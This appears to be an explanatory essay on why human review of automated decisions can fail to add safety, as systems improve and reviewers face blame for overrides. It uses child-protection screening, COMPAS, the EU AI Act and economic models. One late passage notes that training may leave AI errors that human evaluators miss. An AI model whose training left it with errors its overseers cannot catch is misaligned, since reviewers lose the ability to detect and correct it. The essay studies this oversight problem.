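# Why a human in the loop can fail to add safety: overriding automated systems with strong track records

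## What an override is meant to add, and why it might not

With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, an automated system's output before it takes effect. Courts, police forces and welfare offices use such arrangements, and a growing number of laws require them. The usual reason is safety, since the system will sometimes be wrong and the person can then stop it. One objection is that this protection weakens as the system improves, because the person has less reason to disagree with it and eventually less courage to do so.

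In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caseworkers screen calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. Software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a risk score, and the staff then decide whether to investigate. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the score as predicting the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county has stressed that the score does not determine the decision, writing that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions".

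The caseworker is the reviewer, who accepts or overrides the system's output. Suppose the score points towards an investigation, but she knows that the caller is fighting the mother for custody and has made the same allegation before. If she closes the call, she overrides the system's recommendation. If she lets the recommendation stand, she accepts it. Either can be a mistake, and three rates describe how often. The error rate is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before any review. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of right outputs that she overrides. A reviewer who never overrides the system has a false override rate of zero, but her catch rate is also zero.

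Nobody in the office sees these rates directly. The reviewer and her employer see the track record, the system's known history of right and wrong outputs. In child protection that history is patchy, because staff who close a call and hear nothing more do not learn for certain that the child was safe. They do see the paperwork for an override, which, according to county documents Green cites, needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval. As Green reports it, this rule applies only to overrides, so accepting the system's output takes less work whether or not the output is right.

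### Before, during and after

The caseworker decides before anything happens to the family. Much of what people call human oversight happens later. The driver of a partly automated car watches while the system acts, and may have seconds to take over. An official who hears a complaint about an automated refusal of benefits gets involved after the money has stopped.

When a person must approve a decision in advance, nothing happens until she acts. In principle she can take her time over the file, and the main pressure on her is the length of the queue. With monitoring, the system carries on unless the person notices a problem and reacts, so the outcome depends on her attention and speed. Review afterwards has the benefit of hindsight, but somebody has to request it. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey include a right to this kind of later intervention. Green objects that it puts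 the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. Evidence from one of these settings does not automatically apply to the others, so the finding that drivers miss hazards is a poor guide to how a judge will handle a file when she has an afternoon to read it.

### What the power to override supplies

The most obvious benefit of an override is that it can correct errors. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Its developer, Northpointe, acknowledged that the scores could be wrong and told agencies to encourage staff to override them where appropriate. An override only helps if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. Yet Green points out that agencies adopt these systems because they predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

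A better argument for having a reviewer is that the reviewer can know things the system does not. The caseworker can know about the custody dispute without being a better forecaster than the software. Similarly, a pretrial risk score leaves out considerations that a judge has to weigh. The reviewer can keep this advantage even if the system improves a great deal, as long as it does not gain the missing facts. Green doubts that people use this advantage well, because experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest that a risk score leads them to put more weight on risk and less on everything else.

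The arrangement also makes a named person answerable for the result, someone who can give reasons and hear an appeal. Courts have treated this as very important. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is circular, since the tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and consulting it is pointless if it may not change any. Another difficulty is that a person can be answerable for a result over which she had very little power.

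### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to make sure that people who oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk can actually override them. Under the text as amended to 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

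Under the same article, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish two forms of it. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may follow the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. As an example of the second form, Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

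For remote biometric identification, Article 14 goes further and forbids the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the strictest form of advance approval, although national or Union law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

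None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation listed in Annex I. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the Act, a public authority that began scoring benefit claims in 2026 could therefore continue until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, as long as the system's design did not change significantly.

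The duty of awareness may have little effect. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* identifies difficulties in enforcing it, and argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide the systems and neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. Another gap is that Article 14 gives the reviewer the ability to override the system but does not govern what her employer may do to her when an override turns out to be wrong.

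### Green's case against oversight policies

Green's survey is the best-known attempt to examine whether such rules have any basis. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, on the model of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Fourteen require that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

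He argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having a person approve them without review. In many places people do have discretion, but they tend to depart from the algorithm in the wrong cases. No document defines meaningful involvement, and the elements that the documents suggest do not obviously help. For example, explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

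The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a poor tool look safe to adopt and shifts blame for the tool's errors from the officials who bought it to the staff who operate it. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns, from a technical perspective, that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control and that the law risks making the reviewer a scapegoat.

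The 41 documents are not a random sample, since Green found them through searches, news coverage and the records of two tools that he chose because they were controversial. They show what policymakers wrote, while the evidence on behaviour comes from other people's studies, many of them experiments. Green also reports an exception in the Allegheny tool, where one evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. He concedes that better design might improve oversight by some unknown amount, but he would rather make agencies justify the whole arrangement in public before they adopt it.

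He notes that, under European and British data-protection guidance, a decision should count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. That makes sense for a mediocre tool, but a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99 times in 100 would agree with it 99 times in 100. Her record would look much like that of a colleague who approved every decision without opening the file.

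### The control problem

Long before anyone wrote an AI law, engineers and psychologists had noticed that the more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is for its human supervisor to stay engaged enough to step in when it fails. This is sometimes called the control problem. The system may work too fast, or weigh too many variables, for a person to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. People also come to trust a machine that is nearly always right, and their own skills fade while it does the work. The problem does not arise with bad systems, because people who expect errors keep looking for them, and it stops mattering with nearly perfect systems, because there are hardly any errors to miss. The danger lies with systems in between,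 which are right most of the time but still make serious errors.

This account covers attention, trust and skill but leaves out the employer's influence. A reviewer could stay fully alert, spot the error, and still let it through because of the consequences she would face at work for disagreeing.

### The claim in four links

That possibility separates the claim examined here from the older worry about inattention. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion column, gives the popular version of the claim, which is that the AI Act requires a person who can override, and the systems "penalize exactly that person". The full claim consists of several linked steps.

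1. A better system makes each override more likely to be wrong.
2. The reviewer pays for wrong overrides, whether in reputation, money, time or legal risk.
3. The reviewer therefore overrides less.
4. The overrides that she no longer makes include some that would have prevented harm.

Each link in the argument can be tested separately, and each could fail. The claim that overrides of a better system are more often wrong mostly follows from arithmetic, but the arithmetic depends on how well the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad, and on whether that ability changes as the system improves. Whether she is penalized for wrong overrides depends on workplaces and courts. The accountability asymmetry is the difference between the penalty for a wrong override and the penalty for wrongly accepting the system's output. The argument requires the penalty for a wrong override to be larger, but it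 may not be, since the Detroit officers got into trouble for going along with the machine.

Even where the penalty does fall on overrides, reviewers may not respond to it, out of professional pride or because they never learn how their decisions turned out. If they do respond by dropping only their bad overrides, they have become better at their job. Overriding less reduces safety only if they also drop enough good overrides that the harm exceeds the benefit of dropping the bad ones.

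A rival view predicts the opposite problem, that people will override too often. It starts from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. On this view, reviewers still reject too many good outputs from systems with strong track records. Green's own evidence gives this view some support. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead, which raises detention rates.

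The judges' habit is compatible with a wish to avoid blame. They override towards caution, choosing the safer action when the system recommends the riskier one. A judge who follows the tool and releases a man who then commits a violent crime can expect the news to report it. If she detains a man who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody will know, because he was never released. In such a court, the wish to avoid blame would produce more overrides, however good the tool's record.

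## The arithmetic of overriding a system that is usually right

The first link in the claim, that a better system makes each override more likely to be wrong, is mostly a matter of counting. Let e be the system's error rate, s the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. Out of all the outputs, a share s·e are wrong ones that she overrides, and a share f·(1−e) are right ones that she overrides. The share of her overrides that are right is therefore

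s·e / (s·e + f·(1−e)).

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of right ones. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 10,000 outputs contain 1,000 errors. She overrides 800 of these, along with 450 of the 9,000 right outputs, so 64% of her overrides are right. If the error rate is 1%, she overrides 80 wrong outputs and 495 right ones, and the share falls to about 14%. At an error rate of 0.1%, she overrides 8 wrong outputs and about 500 right ones, so only about 1.6% of her overrides are right.

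The reviewer is as good at her job as before, but someone who looked only at her overrides would see that they used to be right about two times in three and are now almost always wrong. Her record can look even worse over a small number of outputs. If she handles 1,000 outputs a year from the system with the 0.1% error rate, she will meet no errors in more than a third of years, and every override she makes in those years will be wrong.

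The same arithmetic applies when one machine checks another. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined a verifier, a model that could replace a plan chosen by majority vote among several candidates. When the majority was large, it was usually right, so the verifier had few errors to correct and many good plans it could replace with worse ones. Using the verifier only on close votes did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably beat the majority there either.

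### Errors removed and errors added

The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed and those she introduced. Their share of all outputs is (1−s)·e + f·(1−e), where e is the system's error rate, s is the share of its errors she corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs she makes wrong. If s is 80% and f is 5%, review cuts an error rate of 10% to 6.5% but raises an error rate of 1% to 5.15%, about five times the system's rate without review. As e approaches zero, the total approaches f, and nearly all the remaining errors are ones she introduced.

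Review removes as many errors as it adds when the system's error rate e equals f/(s+f), which is about 5.9% for this reviewer. At that error rate, half of her overrides are right. Review reduces the number of errors only if the ratio of her catch rate to her false override rate is greater than the system's ratio of right to wrong outputs. Her ratio is 16, while the system's is 9 at an error rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

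People sometimes get worse results by overriding a good system. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%, so they would have done better to copy the model every time.

Some models rule out harm from review by assumption. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the reviewer may miss an error but never changes a right output to a wrong one, so final accuracy is 1−e·(1−s), where e is the system's error rate and s is the share of errors the reviewer corrects. That assumption is reasonable for someone checking a sum, who can prove an error before correcting it, but less so for a caseworker judging a family.

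Review also takes time, so it can be wasteful even if the reviewer never errs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. If an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed item still has a probability r of being wrong, then review is worthwhile only when the system's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. For a perfect reviewer, r is zero, so the system's error rate e must exceed c/L. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a case of this with an AI reviewer checking AI drafts of financial statements. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. When the AI reviewer had the true error rate, it switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near that threshold.

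### Weighing errors by harm

So far a missed error has counted the same as a false override, but organisations often have a reviewer precisely because the two are not equally bad. An unnecessary visit from a caseworker is unpleasant, while a failure to visit can leave a child in danger. If a missed error does H times as much harm as a false override, review pays when

H > f·(1−e) / (s·e).

For the same reviewer, H must exceed about 6.2 when the system's error rate is 1%, and about 62 when it is 0.1%. These figures are the number of false overrides for each correct one. So a reviewer whose overrides are wrong six times out of seven may still add safety.

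The required ratio rises about tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. Missing a bomb is plausibly more than 62 times as bad as searching an innocent passenger's bag. A ratio that high is less plausible when a false override also does serious harm, as when a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

The organisation may care about total harm, but the reviewer also has her own position to think about. Suppose she faces blame a for a wrong override and blame b for a wrong acceptance, and she thinks that the system is wrong in a particular case with probability p. Overriding then costs her (1−p)·a on average, and accepting costs her p·b. If she cares only about blame, she overrides when

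p > a/(a+b).

If a wrong override brings a reviewer four times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, she has to be more than 80% sure the system is wrong before overriding it lowers her expected blame. The same calculation gives the organisation's threshold, with harm in place of blame. If a missed error does the organisation 20 times as much harm as a false override, it wants her to override whenever the probability that the system is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

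When the reviewer thinks a file has between a 4.8% and an 80% chance of being wrong, overriding is better for the organisation but accepting is better for her. At 30%, for example, accepting causes the organisation 6 units of harm on average, while overriding causes 0.7. The reviewer can expect 0.3 units of blame if she accepts and 2.8 if she overrides.

The organisation can't reliably fix this by blaming nobody. If a and b are both zero, the formula is undefined, because blame gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either choice. Her conscience may then lead her to do what the organisation wants, but convenience may lead her not to. In Allegheny County, for example, only an override requires extra paperwork, so a reviewer who faced no blame and wanted only to save effort would never override.

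Even if the organisation blamed her equally for wrong acceptances and wrong overrides, her threshold for overriding would be 50%, so she would still accept the file with a 30% chance of a serious error. To lower her threshold to 4.8%, the organisation would have to penalise her 20 times as heavily for a wrong acceptance as for a wrong override, in proportion to the harm.

Paying a reviewer for accuracy becomes harder as the system improves. If she catches 80% of wrong outputs and never spoils right ones, her work raises accuracy from 90% to 98% when the system's error rate is 10%. When the error rate is 0.1%, her work raises accuracy from 99.9% to 99.98%, so the bonus per percentage point must be a hundred times larger to give her the same reward. Bastani and Cachon found in 2025 that the cost of keeping a person working at the task can grow quickly as the AI gets better. *Overcoming the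 Incentive Collapse Paradox* builds on their result and proves that the cost grows without limit when pay depends only on observed accuracy.

### When nobody sees what an override prevented

The blame formula assumes that somebody eventually finds out who was right. Suppose a bank clerk blocks a transfer that the software had cleared. If the transfer was fraudulent, no money goes missing, and probably nobody confirms the fraud. Her employer sees a delayed payment and perhaps a complaint, just as it would if she had blocked an honest customer, so she often cannot prove that she prevented a loss.

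Some overrides can be checked afterwards. A doctor who orders a biopsy against the software's advice, for example, gets a laboratory result. Overrides are hard to check mainly when they prevent the event that would have shown whether they were right.

Having to prove that an override was right can have a large effect on a reviewer's incentives. Suppose the employer treats every override as wrong unless the reviewer can show that it was right, and she can show this for half of her right overrides. If wrong overrides and wrong acceptances bring equal blame, the probability of system error above which overriding minimizes her expected blame rises from 50% to 67%. If a wrong override brings four times the blame of a wrong acceptance, she never overrides, even when she is certain that the system is wrong. Accepting a known error brings her one unit of blame, while overriding it brings an even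 chance of four units, or two on average.

Missing evidence can also make overriding safer for the reviewer, as it does for the American judges who detain defendants against a tool's recommendation.

### Learning whether the machine is better

A reviewer who sees only some outcomes may also misjudge the system itself. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) examines this most directly, using a model that involves no blame. In the model, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to biopsy each patient, and she also forms her own opinion. She does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is.

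For each patient, she combines the two opinions, giving the machine's more weight the more she believes that it is the better kind. She performs the biopsy if the resulting probability that the patient needs one reaches a fixed level. Whenever she and the machine disagree, she follows her own opinion if her trust in the machine is low and the machine's if her trust is high. She updates her trust only after performing a biopsy, because if she sends the patient home, she never learns whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

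Whether the doctor learns if the machine is better than she is depends on how many patients need a biopsy. If the machine is better and enough patients need one, she eventually learns this. If it is better but too few patients need one, her trust in it rises and falls forever, and she keeps overruling it. If the machine is worse, she learns this when few patients need a biopsy, but when many do, she may become permanently convinced that it is better.

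An example with invented numbers shows how a doctor can lose trust in a good machine. Suppose a better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of the patients who need one and 10% of those who do not, while a worse machine recommends it for 70% and 20%. The doctor's own accuracy lies between the two. One patient in ten needs a biopsy. The doctor's machine is in fact the better kind, and she currently follows its recommendations.

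Out of 100 patients, the machine recommends biopsies for 18, of whom nine need one. Each confirmed case multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by 90/70, or about 1.3, and each unnecessary biopsy halves them. After all 18 biopsies, the odds have fallen about fiftyfold. A worse machine would have led to about 18 unnecessary biopsies instead of nine, but she does not adjust her odds for the patients the machine correctly cleared.

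Eventually she goes back to her own judgement. She then performs biopsies on the patients she suspects and checks the results against the machine's recommendations, whether or not it advised a biopsy. This is fairer evidence, so her trust recovers and the cycle can start again. With these numbers, the formulas of de Véricourt and Gurkan imply that she never settles on whether to trust the machine if fewer than about 23% of patients need a biopsy. If more than about 44% do, she can come to trust a machine permanently even if it is worse than she is.

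The failure disappears if she sees every outcome, or if she draws the correct statistical inference from unverified cases, for instance from how often the machine agrees with her. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how people learn, which the mathematics cannot confirm. The model does show that a doctor with no aversion to algorithms, and nothing to fear from her employer, could still overrule a better machine indefinitely. When ESMT Berlin, the authors' business school, announced the research, it emphasised that frequent overriding need not come from algorithm aversion.

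### A reviewer who adapts

The fall from 64% to 1.6% depended on f staying at 5% however good the system became. But a sensible reviewer who knew that only one output in a hundred was wrong would want stronger evidence before overriding. This would lower her false override rate. It would also lower her catch rate, because some errors look only slightly suspicious.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling decisions from uncertain evidence, can show the size of this trade-off. We assume that her suspicion of right outputs follows a bell curve, and that her suspicion of wrong outputs follows a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards. We set the distance between the curves so that one cut-off gives the original catch rate of 80% and false override rate of 5%. The table shows what happens at other cut-offs for 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. It counts a missed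 error as 20 units of harm and a false override as one.

| When she overrides | Errors caught | False overrides | Overrides that are right | Harm left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0 | 0 | – | 2,000 |
| Above 80% (fourfold blame for wrong overrides) | 12 | 1 | 90% | 1,756 |
| Above 50% (equal blame) | 27 | 10 | 73% | 1,465 |
| Above 4.8% (the organisation's threshold) | 73 | 293 | 20% | 842 |

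If the reviewer overrides the system only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, a threshold of 50%, 83 errors remain instead of 100. A reviewer who uses this threshold, knows the error rate and weighs the evidence correctly can never increase the expected number of errors. At the organisation's threshold there are 320 errors, but 293 of them are false overrides, which do far less harm than missed errors.

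The reviewer who fears blame has by far the highest share of correct overrides, yet she removes only about an eighth of the harm. The reviewer who does what the organisation needs removes more than half of it but is wrong in four overrides out of five. An employer who ranked them by their share of correct overrides would put them in the wrong order.

There is good evidence that people adapt in roughly this way when they look for rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises research by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that people remain about as able to tell targets from other things but require more evidence before reporting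 one, so false alarms fall and misses rise.

The studies they review also suggest that this shift depends on feedback. It is often weaker or absent when people do not learn whether they were right. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback begin to report the rare category more readily. If the same holds at work, a reviewer who never learns how her overrides turned out may keep overriding too many good outputs.

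*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that, in earlier research, people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. In the experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants accepted good advice 88% of the time with the less reliable system and 93% with the more reliable one, which gives false override rates of 12% and 7%. Even 7% is far too high for a system with an error rate of 1%, unless missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides.

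### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

The calculations also assume that a better system's errors are as easy to spot as a worse one's. If improvement removes the obvious errors first, the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition. The software reports a match when two photographs are similar enough. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs each, without revealing the software's results. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the laxest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They rejected a third of the genuine matches, although these were the pairs that the software had rated least alike. Nine of every 12 pairs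 were false, which may also have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

So the reviewer became less useful, with the catch rate falling from about 92% to 79%. But the arrangement as a whole became much safer, because the strictest setting also produced about a hundred times fewer false matches than the laxest. On these figures, the number that got past both the software and the reviewer still fell roughly fortyfold.

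That gain can disappear if the organisation uses the better system more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of undetected errors grows with the volume of outputs, and that reviewers' time does not grow as fast as AI-assisted work can. If the error rate falls tenfold but the organisation processes ten times as many cases, the total number of errors stays the same, and more of them may go undetected if each case gets less attention.

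*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives other reasons to expect that errors by AI systems doing research will be harder to catch. Their mistakes may look unlike human mistakes, so reviewers may not know what to look for. Training may also remove the errors that human evaluators notice and leave the ones they miss. This argument is about future systems, and many errors are relatively easy to catch at present, according to the paper.

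An organisation could send people only the outputs about which the system is unsure. This gives them a higher proportion of errors to catch, but they may still struggle to correct them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI had answered 76 of a group of 122 low-confidence items (62%) wrongly. Seeing the AI's top two answers improved people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items it had got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it had got wrong.

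A person can also be better than the system at detecting errors, particularly when she has information it lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child-protection call workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so s was greater than f. This shows that the workers could recognise some of the errors, but with a system that is right 99 times in 100, human review reduces the number of errors only if s is more than 99 times f.

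## Models of what an override does to the reviewer's standing

The threshold a/(a+b) assumes a given amount of blame for each kind of mistake. Two economic models offer possible explanations for that blame. In one, a reviewer overrides too rarely because a mistake made against the system's advice is worse for her than the same mistake made with it. In the other, she overrides too often because disagreeing with the system makes her look skilled.

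### A recommendation as a reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a reviewer who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a judge can jail a defendant before trial or release him. Suppose releasing a defendant who commits no crime has a benefit of 1, and releasing one who commits a crime does harm of 4. The judge and the designer of the risk tool agree on these values.

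If the probability of harm is p, the judge's expected loss is 4p from releasing the defendant and 1−p from jailing him. The two are equal when p is 1/5, so she releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less.

Now suppose the tool recommends jail. If she releases him anyway and he commits a crime, she suffers an extra personal loss of 5, perhaps through an inquiry or hostile news coverage. Releasing him now costs her 9p, while jailing him still costs 1−p. The highest risk she will tolerate is therefore

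1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%.

She will now jail a man whose risk she puts at 15%, although by the organisation's own values she should release him.

Her estimate of 15% already takes the recommendation into account. The tool may use information she lacks, so its recommendation can reasonably raise her estimate of the defendant's risk. McLaughlin and Spiess object only to the recommendation's other effect, which is to lower her tolerance for risk, because that makes her ignore information that she has and the tool lacks.

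Unlike the reviewer who cares only about blame, this judge also cares about the result. However large the extra loss, she will override the tool when she is certain it is wrong, because she then runs no risk of an error. Paperwork like Allegheny's, however, places a fixed burden on every override, including correct ones. If the effort of releasing a man against the tool's advice is a loss of more than 1 to the judge, she will jail him even when she knows he is harmless.

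The extra loss can come from institutions. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she ignored a recommendation. It can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reviewer treats the recommended action as her starting point and counts anything worse as a loss. An extra loss of 5 in the example then corresponds to weighing losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. With the same weighting, if the tool advised release, the judge would jail the man only if his risk exceeded 36%. Loss aversion therefore makes her more likely to follow the tool whether it advises jail or release.

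Institutions may push reviewers in only one direction. A judge's needless detentions go unnoticed, and a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees how well he would have done the job. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect a smaller penalty for overrides towards caution than for overrides towards risk. This would make a judge reluctant to reject advice to jail someone, but fairly free to reject advice to release him.

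### When to give a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the extra loss never improves the organisation's results and can make giving a recommendation worse than giving none. Such harm can occur if the reviewer knows much more than the tool but is afraid to depart from it.

The damage can also be small. In their simplest example, the reviewer and the tool each have one of two equally informative clues, and harm follows when the clues' total is high enough. With the costs above, the average loss per case is 0.40 if the reviewer works alone and 0.20 if she uses the tool without fear. An extra loss of 5 for overrides towards risk raises the average to about 0.21. Even unlimited fear raises it only to 0.225, which wastes an eighth of the tool's benefit.

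If reviewers are reluctant to override safe recommendations, the tool should make fewer of them and recommend the risky action in some borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess also recommend letting the tool answer "don't know" when it is unsure. In the example, if reviewers weren't afraid to override the tool, it would give that answer in the middle third of cases. They prove that some rule of this kind always does at least as well as the person alone or the machine alone, whichever is better, as long as a mistake made without a recommendation brings no extra loss.

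Some experimental evidence supports choosing recommendations with the reviewer in mind. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), participants making hiring decisions did better with "triage" and "complementary" recommendations than either people or the algorithm did alone. Participants who received ordinary predictions only matched them. The experiment did not test whether fear of blame is why ordinary predictions are less useful.

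The model leaves out the system's track record, so the extra loss stays fixed even when the system improves. A version with risk scores comes closest to including it, because the reviewer loses more from an error when the score pointed more strongly the other way. If a better system gives more extreme scores, overriding it will expose her to larger losses. An employer might also be less forgiving when the reviewer overrode a system known to be right 99% of the time. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from the model.

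### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who predicts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a company's cash flow will rise or fall. She has her own information and sees an algorithm's forecast before making hers. Her manager sees both forecasts and the outcome, then estimates the probability that she is skilled. Her only goal is to make that estimate as high as possible.

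Half of the workers are skilled. Let L be the low-skill worker's accuracy, H the high-skill worker's and A the algorithm's. Weitzner assumes that all three are better than chance and that

L < A < H.

Each worker knows whether she is low-skill or high-skill, but the manager doesn't. Forecasts are most accurate when low-skill workers copy the algorithm and high-skill workers use their own judgement.

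Weitzner shows that this efficient arrangement cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by behaving differently. Under this arrangement, only skilled workers would override the algorithm, so the manager would be certain that anyone who overrode it was skilled, even if her forecast was wrong. If H is 90%, the manager would think a worker who agreed with the algorithm had only a 47% chance of being skilled if the forecast was right, and 9% if it was wrong. Every low-skill worker would therefore want to override the algorithm too, and an override would then no longer prove skill.

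In Weitzner's equilibrium, high-skill workers always report their own view. Low-skill workers who disagree with the algorithm override it some of the time, at a rate where overriding more or less often would not help their reputation. The table applies his equations to an example in which L is 60% and H is 90%.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which a low-skill worker overrides | Accuracy of final forecasts | Accuracy if low-skill workers always copied the algorithm |
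|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 78% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 55% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| 89% | 39% | 83.8% | 89.5% |

Weitzner proves in general that low-skill workers override the algorithm less as it improves. One reason is that their overrides become more likely to be wrong. Another is that skilled workers also disagree with the algorithm less often, so an override becomes weaker evidence of skill.

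But the overrides that remain do more damage. The workers' forecasts are about six percentage points more accurate than the algorithm's with the 70% algorithm, but about five points less accurate with the 89% algorithm. In Weitzner's own example, the three accuracies are 55%, 60% and 62%. Low-skill workers override in more than 98% of disagreements, and the final forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, so the firm would do better using the algorithm alone.

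Weitzner expects the problem to be small when decisions are frequent, because the manager soon learns who is skilled. The model therefore fits an investment decision better than a queue of thousands of similar files.

### Being wrong along with the system

The two models differ most clearly over what happens to a reviewer who accepts the system's output and is wrong. In Weitzner's equilibrium with the 80% algorithm, the manager starts by giving each worker a 50% chance of being skilled. That chance rises to 73% for a worker who overrides the algorithm and is right, and to 54% for one who accepts its forecast and is right. It falls to 31% for a worker who overrides the algorithm and is wrong. It falls further, to 13%, for one who accepts a wrong forecast, because a skilled worker would probably have seen the mistake.

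In Weitzner's model, a worker looks worse when she and the algorithm are both wrong than when only she is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the reverse, that an error is worse for the reviewer when she went against the recommendation.

The accountability asymmetry therefore points in opposite directions. In Weitzner's example, a wrong override leaves the worker's reputation about 22 points lower than acceptance would have, and a wrong acceptance leaves it 60 points lower than an override would have. With these losses as a and b, a/(a+b) is 27%, so she should override when the algorithm's chance of being wrong is higher than that. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the algorithm, its chance of being wrong is also 27%, so she is willing to override it even though she will be wrong in 73% of such cases.

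Which model fits a workplace depends on how managers react when the reviewer and the system make the same error. They may excuse her because the system got it wrong too, or blame her because they employed her to catch such errors.

### When the system beats every worker

Weitzner's result requires some workers to be better than the algorithm. He remarks that if the algorithm were always better, there would be no need to use the worker's information, and he does not analyse that case. The following account of it is inferred from his equations and is not a result in his paper.

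Suppose the algorithm's accuracy rises to 95%, while the workers' accuracies stay at 60% and 90%. It is now best for everyone to accept every forecast. This can be an equilibrium, because nobody gains by overriding if the manager does not treat an unexpected override as a sign of skill.

In a second equilibrium, the manager still expects skilled workers to trust their own judgement. Skilled workers override the algorithm every time they disagree with it, although they are right in only 32% of those cases. Low-skill workers imitate them in 31% of their own disagreements with the algorithm. Overriding raises a worker's apparent chance of being skilled from 50% to 83% if she is right and lowers it only to 45% if she is wrong, so it is a good bet for someone who cares only about her reputation. The final forecasts are about 87% accurate, eight percentage points lower than the algorithm's.

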